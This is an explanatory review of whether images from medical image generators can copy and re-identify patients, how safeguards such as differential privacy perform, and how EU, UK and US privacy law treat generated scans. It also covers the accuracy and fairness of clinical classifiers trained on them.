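A chest X-ray is distinctive enough to be matched to other X-rays of the same patient. *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on 112,120 real X-rays of 30,805 patients to judge whether two X-rays show the same person. On 100,000 test pairs, half of them from the same patient, its accuracy was 95.6% and its AUROC was 0.994. A version tuned to miss fewer matches recognised 97% of matching pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New diseases made almost no difference. *X-ray Recognition* (Liang, 2023) also reports surprisingly accurate matching.

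Images of other parts of the body may identify patients just as easily. Scardace and colleagues cite research that re-identified people from brain MRI with 100% accuracy. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* warns that a brain MRI can include facial features, in which case someone might need only a photograph to identify the patient.

An attacker could identify a source patient from a release of synthetic X-rays only if the attacker had an X-ray labelled with her name and the release contained a replica of one of her scans. Even then, a search of a large release would also produce false matches. Packhäuser and colleagues' best network wrongly matched 889 of 50,000 pairs of X-rays from different patients. At that rate, comparing one X-ray with a release of 100,000 images would produce about 1,800 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity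 works better. In the team's tests, the closest X-ray belonged to the same patient 99.6% of the time, but nearly all the searches had a true match to find, whereas most patients would have no match in a synthetic release.

The flaws radiologists noticed in replicas may not protect patients from being re-identified. The matching network relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs, and worked equally well on X-rays with and without foreign objects. A replica that lacks a wire or a few small vessels could still reproduce the shape of the patient's ribs.

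None of these experiments went all the way from a released synthetic image to a patient's name. Dar and colleagues warn that someone could trace a copy back to the patient, but they base this on the matching research and did not test it themselves. There is good evidence that generators can produce replicas and that software can match real X-rays. An attack combining the two is plausible, and hospitals should plan for it, but these studies did not measure how often it would succeed.

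### How well the safeguards work

Removing duplicates before training takes little effort and is worth doing. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research, reports that it reduces memorisation in large general models. But Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, still recovered training images from systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Hospitals face a harder problem with patients who have many similar scans. Limiting the number of scans per patient might help more than deleting identical files.

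Changes to training can do more to reduce memorisation. When Dar and colleagues randomly flipped and slightly rotated the source scans during training, the share of X-rays memorised fell from 32.6% to 5.6%, about the detector's false-alarm rate. The share fell only from 48.2% to 27.1% for knee MRI, and from 40.5% to 36.0% for the tiny heart CT set. Smaller models also memorised less in most of the datasets. In Dutt and colleagues' benchmark, the three generators trained by adjusting only a small set of added parameters had the fewest high-risk scans. But they also followed captions poorly, which may explain part of the improvement.

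Filtering removes suspicious images after generation. Suppose a filter performed as well on the invented release of 100,000 X-rays with 100 replicas as Dar and colleagues' detector did on X-rays, catching 83% of copies and clearing 94% of the rest. The hospital would discard 83 replicas and about 5,800 harmless images. It could easily replace the harmless ones, but 17 replicas would remain. A filter like the ones Koeken and colleagues tested could force the hospital to discard most of the release. Filtering also doesn't protect patients if the hospital publishes the generator, because anyone can then produce unfiltered images.

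Differential privacy is the only one of these safeguards that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take two sets of source scans, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one image, which is how *From Easy to Hard* (2025) applies the definition to image generators. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

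Here $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. A generator trained without a woman's X-ray would almost never reproduce it, so with a small $\varepsilon$ a generator trained on it would almost never reproduce it either. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each image's effect on training and adding noise.

The guarantee weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon=1$, a membership attack with a 1% false-alarm rate can identify at most about 2.7% of the scans used in training, compared with the 41% that Zhao and colleagues achieved on unprotected X-rays. At $\varepsilon=10$, the multiplier $e^\varepsilon$ is about 22,000 and the formula rules out almost nothing, although a particular generator may leak much less than the formula allows. If the guarantee protects single images and a patient has ten X-rays in the archive,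 $\varepsilon=1$ for each image amounts to $\varepsilon=10$ for that patient, so hospitals should ask for the figure per patient.

Differential privacy lowers the quality of generated images. *DPImageBench* (2025), which compares differentially private generators, found that image quality improves as $\varepsilon$ rises, and Nasr and colleagues judged in 2023 that existing privacy techniques did not offer an acceptable trade-off. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) gives figures for chest X-rays, though for classifiers rather than generators. On one collection, a classifier trained from scratch scored 76.5 without differential privacy and 51.8, close to guessing, with $\varepsilon$ at or below 1. Relaxing the limit to 9 raised the score only to 52.4. A classifier pretrained on chest X-rays without differential privacy reached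 83.5 under the strictest limit. A generator might benefit from the same pretraining, but the privacy guarantee would not cover the patients whose X-rays were used for it.

Controlled access protects patients by reducing the number of people who can attempt an attack. The British expert group on synthetic data prefers it to differential privacy because it leaves the images accurate. How much it helps depends on what the hospital shares. *Classifier-Derived Guidance for Diffusion-Based Medical Dataset Distillation* recommends assessing access to the images separately from access to the model's parameters. Sharing only the images blocks attacks that need to run the generator, but approved users can still see any replicas. Those users may well work in hospitals, where named X-rays are easiest to find. An agreement not to re-identify anyone would deter most of them, though it would be hard to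 enforce against someone who searched in private.

### What would settle the question for one generator

A hospital could check fairly reliably whether a particular release contains copied scans by comparing every generated image with every scan used to train the generator, and with scans of patients from the same hospital who were not in the training data. If the generated images were no closer to the training patients' scans than to the others, even among the most similar pairs, that would be good evidence against copying. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) describes a similar test, in which no patient appears in both groups and three separately trained networks measure similarity.

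The auditors should first test their detector by hiding known copies among the outputs, some of them flipped, shifted or faded. Suppose it finds 60% of these and then finds nothing in the release. If the release contained five replicas, the chance of missing them all would be about 1%, provided the misses were independent. They might not be, since a detector that misses one altered copy will probably miss others like it, so radiologists should also examine the closest pairs. Another option is to plant marked images in the training set and see whether the generator reproduces them, but *Responsible Diffusion* warns that this can underestimate leakage in models that leak little.

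The hospital should report results separately for rare diseases and small groups, and give the number of patients affected. If it plans to publish the generator, it also needs to prompt it with exact training captions and run membership attacks with full access to the model. The results would apply only to that version of the generator and that form of release, so the hospital would have to test again after retraining on new scans. Training with differential privacy at a small $\varepsilon$ per patient would make much of this testing unnecessary, provided the images were still good enough to use.

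Only someone with access to the source scans can carry out the full audit. A company that downloads synthetic X-rays has to rely on the hospital's results. If it generates them itself with a general-purpose model such as Nano Banana, there is no hospital audit to rely on. Nasr and colleagues note that LAION, a public image collection used to train image generators, contained medical images of several patients that someone had released by mistake. Only the developer of a general-purpose model could check whether the model had memorised scans like those.

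## When generated images count as personal health data

If an audit finds that a few of a hospital's generated scans are replicas, what the hospital must do next depends on whether those images, and the thousands released with them, still count as information about patients. The same question applies to the generator, a file of numbers that can produce more such images. The images and the generator need separate answers because a hospital may release the images with or without the generator.

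In the EU, whether generated images count as personal health data depends on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data. The GDPR restricts the use of health data more tightly than most other kinds of personal data, but it does not restrict a company from copying, selling or keeping anonymous images.

### Two questions in European law

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026. They are meant to replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft covers all kinds of data and deals with synthetic data mainly in one paragraph on inference, so applying it to scans takes some interpretation.

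The Board considers information anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if it relates to a person who is neither identified nor identifiable.

Information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. A photograph of a woman relates to her through its content. The value of her house relates to her through its purpose if the tax office uses it to calculate her tax. A taxi firm's location data, collected to plan routes, can relate to the drivers through its effect if it also shows when they take breaks.

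An ordinary generated X-ray doesn't seem to relate to any source patient by its content, purpose or effect. It describes nobody's chest, the company uses it to train software rather than to make decisions about the people in the archive, and none of them will be treated differently because of it. If so, the image is anonymous, and there is no need to test whether a patient can be identified from it. A replica of a patient's image does relate to that patient by its content, as does a real chest CT with a generated nodule added.

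The Board adds that information can relate to a person even if the link appears only after processing. A hospital therefore can't answer the first question without comparing its generated images with the source scans.

The second question is how likely identification is. Identifying a person means distinguishing her from others so that someone could treat her differently, even without knowing her name. The chance of this has to be insignificant in practice, though not zero, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The Board lists rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists and criminals among the people who might try.

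The Board cautions against the common reassurance that nobody has a motive to identify patients, because motives change and patients can be identified by accident. A company that lacks the skill to identify patients still has the means if it could easily hire someone who has that skill. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical safeguards, but it carries less weight than a legal prohibition.

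### One scan in two organisations' hands

The answer to the second question can differ from one holder to another. The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the failure of Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments, then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

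According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may effectively prevent outsiders from identifying anyone. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation collecting it can identify them. The SRB knew who had written each comment, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient even if Deloitte could never have identified the writers.

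Most generated images are an easier case than the comments Deloitte received, because the comments came from real people and the images only imitate scans. An image that replicates a real patient's scan may be harder. A short comment about a bank reveals little about who wrote it once the name is removed, but a replica contains the patient's anatomy, which software can match to another scan of the same patient. The code protected the shareholders only because Deloitte couldn't link it to a name, and a hospital can't replace the anatomy in an image with a code.

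Under the ruling on the duty to inform, a hospital that collects identifiable scans can't withhold its plans from patients on the ground that the company receiving the data won't be able to identify them. Sending out a generated X-ray that matches nobody probably doesn't transfer any patient's data. Even so, the EDPB wants organisations to state clearly that they will use personal data to produce anonymous data, and not to call the result "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people can still be identified.

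The Court of Justice sent this case back to the lower court. *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the case then ended without another judgment. Thomas Zerdick, who had represented the EDPS, told the IAPP that the 2025 judgment remains authoritative on what counts as personal data.

Lawyers and campaigners read that judgment differently. Sidley, a law firm, concludes that whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them and what that holder can realistically do. The digital-rights group EDRi argues in *When data relate to us* that identifiability depends on "what anyone could reasonably do with the information", and that data should stay protected whoever holds them. A company with no patient records could therefore hold a replica as anonymous data on Sidley's reading, but probably not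 on EDRi's, because many people who work in hospitals could link the replica to a patient.

The EDPB mostly follows the first reading but adds a condition that brings it closer to the second in many real cases. If a company is reasonably likely to pass the images to somebody else, and nobody can rule out that the recipient could identify a patient, the images are personal data for that transfer and for the recipient, and indirectly for the company too. So a company that plans to publish its training set can't judge anonymity only by its own ability to identify patients.

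### Three tests for a set of images

For cases that aren't obvious, the EDPB proposes a technical assessment, which a hospital can do in two ways. Under the contextual approach, the hospital considers each organisation or person who might get the images and what each could do with them. Under the simplified approach, it ignores those differences and asks whether anybody could identify a patient. The simplified approach is easier and more cautious. It isn't a separate legal standard, so a complainant can't use it to prove that a hospital's images are personal data.

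In one of the Board's examples of the contextual approach, a research institute lists everyone who might obtain its table of diagnoses, from its own staff to hackers, and asks whether any of them would know that a given patient was in it. A company with generated X-rays could similarly ask who has both access to the images and named scans of the source patients. For a free download such as RoentGen-v2's, the list would include every radiology department in the world, and the simplified approach would give much the same answer with less work.

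Either way, the hospital then applies three criteria:

| Criterion | Data meet it if |
|---|---|
| No record isolation | they contain no unique combination of values relating to one individual |
| No linkage | nobody can connect a record with other information about the same individual |
| No inference | nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from them |

If the images meet all three criteria, the hospital can safely treat them as anonymous. If they fail one, it has to investigate further, because the images may still not identify anyone.

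A replica will almost always fail the first criterion. The EDPB notes that a record is more likely to be unique the more values it has, and a single CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 values. A generated image that matches nobody is also unique, but it passes because it isn't a record of any individual. Undiscovered replicas are harder to classify, because the draft defines a record as values "known to relate to the same individual", and nobody yet knows that the replica relates to anyone. The sensible reading is that the hospital has to check generated images for replicas.

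The linkage criterion is also hard for a replica to meet. The Board thinks data are likely to pass if nobody has recorded them elsewhere, or if they describe a bodily state that varies over time and is similar in many patients. Heart rate might qualify, but the shape of an adult's skull changes little over time and appears in every head scan the patient has. Small errors in the copy may not prevent linkage, since the Board warns that noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways.

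The Board expressly connects the third criterion with AI models and synthetic data. This criterion distinguishes conclusions about a person's own data from conclusions about people in general. Suppose a bank learns from old, anonymised loan records that customers of a certain kind tend to default, and uses this to assess a new applicant. The conclusion affects the applicant but doesn't make the old records personal data. Likewise, a pneumonia detector trained on generated X-rays can diagnose a patient without those X-rays becoming information about that patient.

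The Board sets out a test for telling the two apart. Let $D$ be the source scans and $D'$ the same scans without those of one patient, Anna. Let $A(D)$ and $A(D')$ be the images a hospital would generate from each. Suppose somebody who already knows $K$ about Anna wants to find out whether $S$ is true, for example that she has had a stroke. The hospital should compare

$$P\left(S \mid A(D), K\right)\quad\text{and}\quad P\left(S \mid A(D'), K\right)$$

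which are the chances that person would give to $S$ after seeing each set of images. If they are the same, the person has learned only about patients in general. If the first is clearly more accurate, the images reveal something that came from Anna's scans.

Differential privacy limits this kind of difference, so training with a small $\varepsilon$ per patient would be strong evidence that the images meet the criterion. Without it, a hospital with 10,000 source patients would in principle have to train 10,000 more generators, each leaving out a different patient. A test that takes less computation is to train ten generators, each leaving out a different tenth of the patients, and check whether the images resemble the omitted patients as closely as they resemble the rest.

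Generated images can fail the third criterion through membership inference even if none is a replica. In the Board's example, someone works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex belongs to a rowing club. A generator trained only on an HIV clinic's scans would raise the same problem more seriously, because inferring that a person's scan was in the training data would reveal that they had attended the clinic.

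On accuracy, the Board says a method of identification can succeed even if it works on only one person in a large dataset. But it also says a method isn't good enough to count if someone uses it to infer the salaries of a company's employees, gets one right and can't tell which. A hospital whose release contains a few replicas could argue that its images resemble the salary case, because an outsider can't tell which images they are.

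### When the generator itself is personal data

An image generator contains numbers adjusted during training, not pictures. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data, because they hold statistical relationships between fragments of text rather than records of people. The same argument could be made for image generators.

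The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's numbers, and if someone can extract it by means reasonably likely to be used, the model isn't anonymous. The Opinion covers any model trained on personal data, including a generator trained on identifiable scans. It may still apply if a European hospital removes the names before training, since the hospital could still match the scans to its own patients.

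A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting source patients' data directly from it and the chance of obtaining such data from its output, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. This must be true for every person whose data went into training. A generator that can reproduce the scans of three patients out of 10,000 fails because the risk to those three is more than insignificant, even though the average risk is only 0.03%.

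Some models cannot be considered anonymous because they are designed to produce data about a person whose data trained them. The Opinion gives the example of a generator tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic her. The medical equivalent would be a generator tuned on one patient's scans to produce images of how her tumour might grow.

For other models, the data protection authority decides case by case, based on the developer's documentation. Useful evidence includes steps to limit the personal data used in training, to make people less identifiable and to resist the latest attacks. The authority should also consider what someone could do with direct access to the model, so filtering the released images won't help a hospital that also publishes its generator. A hospital that keeps the generator on its own computers faces fewer potential attackers, but the Board still expects it to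 allow for leaks.

The Opinion also covers the case where a hospital trains a generator without a legal basis and then passes it to a company. If the generator still contains personal data, the company should have made an appropriate check that it wasn't trained unlawfully, looking at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. If the generator is anonymous by the time it is passed on, the hospital has still broken the law, but that breach shouldn't affect the company's use of the generator.

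That outcome will trouble people who think patients should keep a say over what others make from their scans, because a product can be lawful even if its development began unlawfully. But the outcome depends on proof of anonymity, which few developers of image generators could supply today.

### The proposal to change the definition

The European Commission wants to write the holder-by-holder approach into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws published on 19 November 2025, would add three sentences to the definition of personal data, according to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. The first would state that information isn't personal data for everyone just because one organisation can identify the person. The second would state that it isn't personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to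 use. The third would state that it doesn't become personal data for that organisation just because a later recipient could identify the person.

The third sentence would make the most difference to generated images. It conflicts with the EDPB's position that images can become personal data for a company because of where it might send them. Under it, a company could send scans to a hospital that had treated the source patients, and the scans would remain non-personal data for the company.

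EU governments rejected the change in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which keeps the existing definition of personal data (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They had opposed the new definition since February, with support from the EDPB and the EDPS, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

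Defenders of the Commission's version partly blame the regulators. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that they have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would interpret any new exemption just as narrowly. But however regulators interpret the new definition, a hospital would gain little from it because it holds the archive and can identify the patients. The companies that receive the hospital's images would benefit instead.

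The Council did accept some changes that could affect training. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Council's text clarifies when someone counts as identifiable and adds safeguards to a proposed exception for using sensitive data to develop AI systems. If that exception survives, a hospital might be able to rely on it to train a generator on identifiable scans. *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (Tar, 2026) reports that the European Parliament received a first draft of its own report in July. The Parliament has to settle its position before talks with the Council can begin, and the current definition applies until those talks finish.

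### Britain's motivated intruder

UK law kept the GDPR's definition of personal data after Brexit. The Information Commissioner's Office, which completed its main anonymisation guidance in March 2025, also accepts that information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The guidance covers information in general, but its best-known test applies quite well to medical images.

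The test is whether a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with no prior knowledge, could identify somebody in the data. The intruder can search the internet, use libraries and ask people questions, but normally has no specialist skills and doesn't break into buildings or computers. If the intruder would probably fail, that is good evidence that the data are anonymous.

A replica of a chest X-ray might pass the motivated intruder test, because the intruder would need another X-ray with the patient's name on it, and public libraries don't hold these. A patient is much easier to identify from a replica of a whole-head CT, because software can reconstruct a face from the scan and the intruder can compare it with named photographs online. Organisations should also consider people who know more than the standard intruder, most obviously radiographers and other hospital staff.

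In its separate guidance on synthetic data, the ICO tells organisations to consider attacks such as membership inference and warns that people with unusual characteristics are harder to protect.

In 2023 the PHG Foundation produced a fuller legal analysis for the MHRA, *Are synthetic health data 'personal data'?*, which covers synthetic health data as a whole. According to the foundation's page *Synthetic data in health-related research*, it evaluates the legal framework, regulators' guidance and commentary to establish when the law might apply. The regulators' "orthodox" presumption is that such data stay personal until somebody shows otherwise. A hospital would therefore have to audit its generated scans before treating them as anonymous, and a company that couldn't get the source scans could never rebut the presumption on its own.

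For images from a diffusion model, the orthodox presumption that they are personal data is safer, given the measured rates at which these models copy training images. The opposite presumption would suit physics-based simulations. It also has some merit more generally, because most generated images match no real person, and presuming that they are personal data makes every user of a harmless set prove that it contains no match.

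In British law, section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for them. A prosecutor could use this against someone who matched coded scans to names. It is less clear whether a replica counts as "de-identified personal data", since nobody de-identified it and the hospital may have thought it did not show a real patient.

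### HIPAA's two routes

Whether American health-privacy law applies depends first on which organisation holds the information. HIPAA applies to most hospitals, doctors and insurers, and to "business associates", the companies that handle patient information on their behalf. It protects health information that identifies an individual or could reasonably be used to identify one. This protection lasts for 50 years after a patient's death, whereas the GDPR covers only the living.

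A hospital can argue that HIPAA never protected an ordinary generated scan, because the scan doesn't describe any individual's health. This argument is reasonable for images that match no real person, but the hospital has to know that they don't. Most hospitals will also want the security of an approved de-identification method. HIPAA offers two, and neither mentions generated images.

The first is the safe harbour, a checklist. The hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to patients and their relatives, employers or household members, including names, most dates, record numbers and device serial numbers. It must also have no actual knowledge that anyone could use what remains to identify a patient.

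Much of this is easy for a generated scan. It has no record number unless someone attaches one, although the generator may reproduce lettering that technicians had printed on the source scans. Some items are harder:

- "Full-face photographs and any comparable images." This might cover a head scan from which software can build a face, but the rule doesn't mention scans. A chest X-ray shouldn't be affected.
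- Biometric identifiers, with fingerprints and voiceprints as examples. A replica of a skull could identify someone in a similar way.
- Any other unique identifying characteristic. If matching software can recognise a patient by her ribs, a replica arguably contains one.

A generated face that depicts no real person shouldn't fall under the first item, because the list covers identifiers of actual people. A cautious hospital may remove such faces anyway, because it can't tell an invented face from a copied one without checking.

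The other route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is a "very small" risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient from the images, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the reasons. HHS sets no number for "very small". This route fits generated images better because an expert can compare them with the source scans, test the detector on planted copies and consider who will receive them.

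The safe harbour can favour hospitals that don't check their generated images for replicas. In guidance from 2012, HHS explains that knowing about studies of re-identification methods doesn't by itself amount to actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient in a particular dataset. A hospital that has read about replicas but never searched for any may therefore still qualify. If it audits the images and finds three, it can no longer claim ignorance of them, which leaves it in a weaker legal position at least until it removes them.

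HIPAA also lets a hospital use patients' records to create de-identified information without asking the patients. It can pass the records to a business associate for that purpose, even if it doesn't intend to use the result. So a hospital could hire a company to train a generator on named scans, provided their agreement allows it. The permission covers creating information that identifies nobody, and a generator that produces replicas of its training scans doesn't quite do that. If the hospital is also conducting research on the generator, it may need patients' authorisation or a waiver.

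Under American law, the generator's own status as personal health data is the least certain. HIPAA's safe harbour suits a trained model poorly, because deleting names from the training set doesn't remove scans that the generator has memorised. An expert with full access to the model could assess the risk by trying to extract those scans. HIPAA's text doesn't mention trained models, so a hospital that publishes one is relying on the expert's assessment and on HHS agreeing with it.

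### Fifty thousand head scans

A hospital trains a generator on head CTs from 10,000 living patients and gives 50,000 generated scans to a company that has no patient records and will use them to build a detector for bleeding in the brain. Each scan includes the skin, so software can draw a face from it. Six months later, the hospital improves its software for detecting copies and finds that three of the generated scans are replicas of three patients' scans.

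The EU hospital has the source scans and the names, so the three replicas are personal health data for it. The other 49,997 images may well relate to nobody, but under the EDPB's draft, a set that mixes personal and anonymous data counts as personal data if the holder doesn't treat the two parts separately. The hospital can fix this by removing the replicas and retesting the rest. If its detector finds about 60% of planted copies, three discoveries suggest about five replicas in total, so the hospital should look for two more.

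Whether the images are anonymous for the company depends mainly on the faces. The company could run all 50,000 through a face-search service, or pay someone else to do it. Suppose the service wrongly matches one invented face in a thousand to a real person. The company would get about 50 false matches and at most three true ones, with no way to tell them apart. This resembles the Board's salary example and suggests that the images are anonymous for the company.

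A search that starts from a known person is more dangerous. An employee who suspects that a neighbour was a patient could compare one photograph with every face in the set, and a very close match would be hard to dismiss. If the hospital had removed the faces from the scans, the employee would need a named head scan of the neighbour, which he almost certainly doesn't have. The company would then have a good case that the images were anonymous in its hands.

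The company could still lose that case if it sends the set to a partner hospital that has treated one of the three patients. The partner may be able to match the scan to the patient, and in the EDPB's view the images then become personal data for both the company and the partner. If the company is building the detector on the original hospital's instructions, the law treats it as an extension of that hospital, and the three replicas are personal data for it from the start.

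The hospital has probably disclosed three people's health data by accident. If this counts as a personal data breach, the hospital must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high. In practice, the hospital would ask the company to delete the three images and confirm that nobody had copied them or passed them on.

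The company can probably keep the detector. A program that reports whether a scan shows bleeding is very unlikely to reproduce one of the 50,000 images used to train it. If the detector contains no personal data, the reasoning in the EDPB's Opinion suggests that an earlier breach shouldn't prevent its use. The company would have been in a worse legal position if the hospital had handed over the generator, because the generator could produce images of the same three patients again.

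If the hospital were in Ohio and had relied on the safe harbour with the faces left in, the three replicas would probably fail the checklist, because an image of a real patient's face is hard to distinguish from a full-face photograph for this purpose. If it had removed the faces, it could say that it met the checklist and had no actual knowledge of any replicas when it sent the images. That defence would cover the original release, but not sending the same three images to anyone else after the audit.

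An expert determination might be easier to defend. The expert could have concluded that a company with no patient records was very unlikely to identify anyone from scans without faces, even if a few were replicas. HIPAA refers to the expected recipient, so this reasoning is close to the European contextual approach. It wouldn't support posting the same images publicly, because the expected recipients would then include every hospital that has scanned those patients.

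If the replicas were protected information after all, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital would consider how identifiable the images are, who received them, whether anyone viewed them and what it has done to reduce the risk. It would have a decent argument if the company promptly deleted the three unlabelled scans. If the argument fails, the hospital must notify the three patients within 60 days of discovering the breach. Payment for the images would make matters worse, because selling protected health information generally requires each patient's authorisation.

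The American company has fewer duties than a European one. If it isn't a business associate, HIPAA doesn't bind it, and a patient would have to seek protection under state law or the company's contract with the hospital. A European company that holds personal data is directly subject to the GDPR, however it obtained the data.

### Rulings that would settle the case

European lawyers could reasonably disagree about several points in the head scan case, including whether three replicas make the whole set of 50,000 scans personal data for a company that can't find them. The EDPB's rule on mixed sets suggests that they do if the replicas themselves are personal data for the company, but its salary example suggests that the replicas may not be. The final guidelines could settle this for regulators by adding a worked example on generated scans that states the number of replicas and the recipient's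 abilities.

But guidelines don't bind the courts, so settling the disagreement over *EDPS v SRB* would require either a change to the GDPR's definition or another judgment from the Court of Justice, preferably about a recipient that can't identify anyone but might pass the data to somebody who can. A case about a trained model would be even more useful, because the court would have to decide whether a generator that can reproduce a patient's scan contains that scan. The three patients in the head-scan case could bring such a case if the hospital told them what had happened.

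HHS could answer the questions about US law without a court ruling by updating its 2012 guidance. It would need to decide whether a head scan with a recoverable face is a "comparable image" and whether a generator that has memorised scans is itself protected health information. It could also remove the incentive not to check generated images, by stating that a hospital can't rely on the safe harbour for these images until it has compared them with the source scans.

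## What generated images do to the accuracy and fairness of clinical AI

Developers who train clinical AI on generated images usually promise a model that is more accurate or works better for groups with few archived scans. Only results on real patients can support either promise. Peng and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator. The classifier scored an AUROC of 0.994 on other Nano Banana X-rays, but 0.877 and 0.792 on two collections of real X-rays.

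### Training on generated images alone

Peng and colleagues generated just 300 images for each disease and trained classifiers on 220 of them. Classifiers trained on the same number of real X-rays did only slightly better on both real collections (0.845 on the second), and neither difference was statistically significant.

This doesn't show that synthetic images are as good as real ones, because the researchers did not design the study to prove that they are no worse, and some of the results are imprecise. For kidney stones on CT, the model trained on real images scored 0.749 and the one trained on synthetic images scored 0.711, with a plausible range of 0.600 to 0.823. Matching 220 real X-rays also means little for a company that can get tens of thousands.

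For retinal detachment, the choice of test patients affected scores more than the kind of training image did. The model trained on generated photographs scored 0.963 on a public collection but only 0.663 on a private one. VisionFM, an existing model for eye images, fell slightly further, from 0.937 to 0.628. Testing only on the public collection would have greatly overstated how well either model performed on the private one.

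AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks patients. Doctors need its risk estimates to be calibrated as well, meaning that about 30 in 100 patients given a 30% risk have the disease. The models trained on generated images were better calibrated than those trained on real data for pneumonia and kidney stones, but they tended to overestimate the risk on other tasks.

Larger studies have found losses that range from slight to serious. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on either 38,000 real CT slices or 38,000 generated ones to find blood clots in the lungs. On 4,000 real slices from other patients, the classifiers trained on real slices scored 0.872 and those trained on generated slices scored 0.862. The loss was larger on a second collection, from Stanford.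 The team did not analyse the results by age or sex.

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared training on 5,000 real chest X-rays with training on 5,000 generated ones, using 500 real X-rays for testing. Training on generated images lowered the AUROC by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for both fractures and fluid around the lungs. Their generator made images only 128 pixels square, so a better generator might cause a smaller loss. But an average across all diseases could easily hide a loss of that size in one of them.

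### Combining generated and real images

Most developers have some real scans and want to know whether generated ones would add anything. Moroianu and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, using 66,000 real X-rays from Boston and 565,000 from their generator, RoentGen-v2. They trained classifiers on the real images, the synthetic images or a mixture, and also tried training on the synthetic images first and then on the real ones. These are the average AUROCs on real X-rays from four of the five test collections:

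| Test X-rays | Real only | Synthetic only | Mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stanford (CheXpert) | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| Spain (PadChest) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Vietnam (VinDr) | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing generated images with real ones made no difference on the X-rays from Boston, where the source scans came from, but it helped on the Stanford and Spanish X-rays. Training on the generated images first and then on real X-rays helped on all five collections, by an average of 6.5%. This is probably because the later training corrects some of what the classifier wrongly learned from the generated images.

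Some of the gain may come from extra training on chest X-rays, whether real or synthetic. The classifiers in the last column had two rounds of training on chest X-rays, and no classifier in the study had a first round on other real X-rays, so the comparison doesn't prove that the images had to be synthetic.

After training on the synthetic images, a classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000. A hospital that downloads the images could therefore need far fewer real X-rays of its own. But training the generator took 68,000 real X-rays, so the total amount of patient data did not fall.

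Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) found in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* that the order of training mattered even more with few real images. They scored classifiers for detecting COVID-19 on chest CT in ten groups defined by age and sex, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the worst-served group, a classifier trained on 58,499 real slices scored 0.17, and one trained on a mix of 500 real and 40,000 synthetic slices scored 0.16. A classifier trained first on the same synthetic slices and then on 585 real ones scored 0.52.

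The last figure is probably too good. The team trained the generator on patients held back from classifier training, and appears to have tested the classifiers on the same patients. If so, the synthetic slices gave the classifiers information about the test patients during training. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* warns that such overlap can overstate the benefit. The claim that the method needs only a hundredth of the real data also doesn't count the 62,829 real slices used to train the generator.

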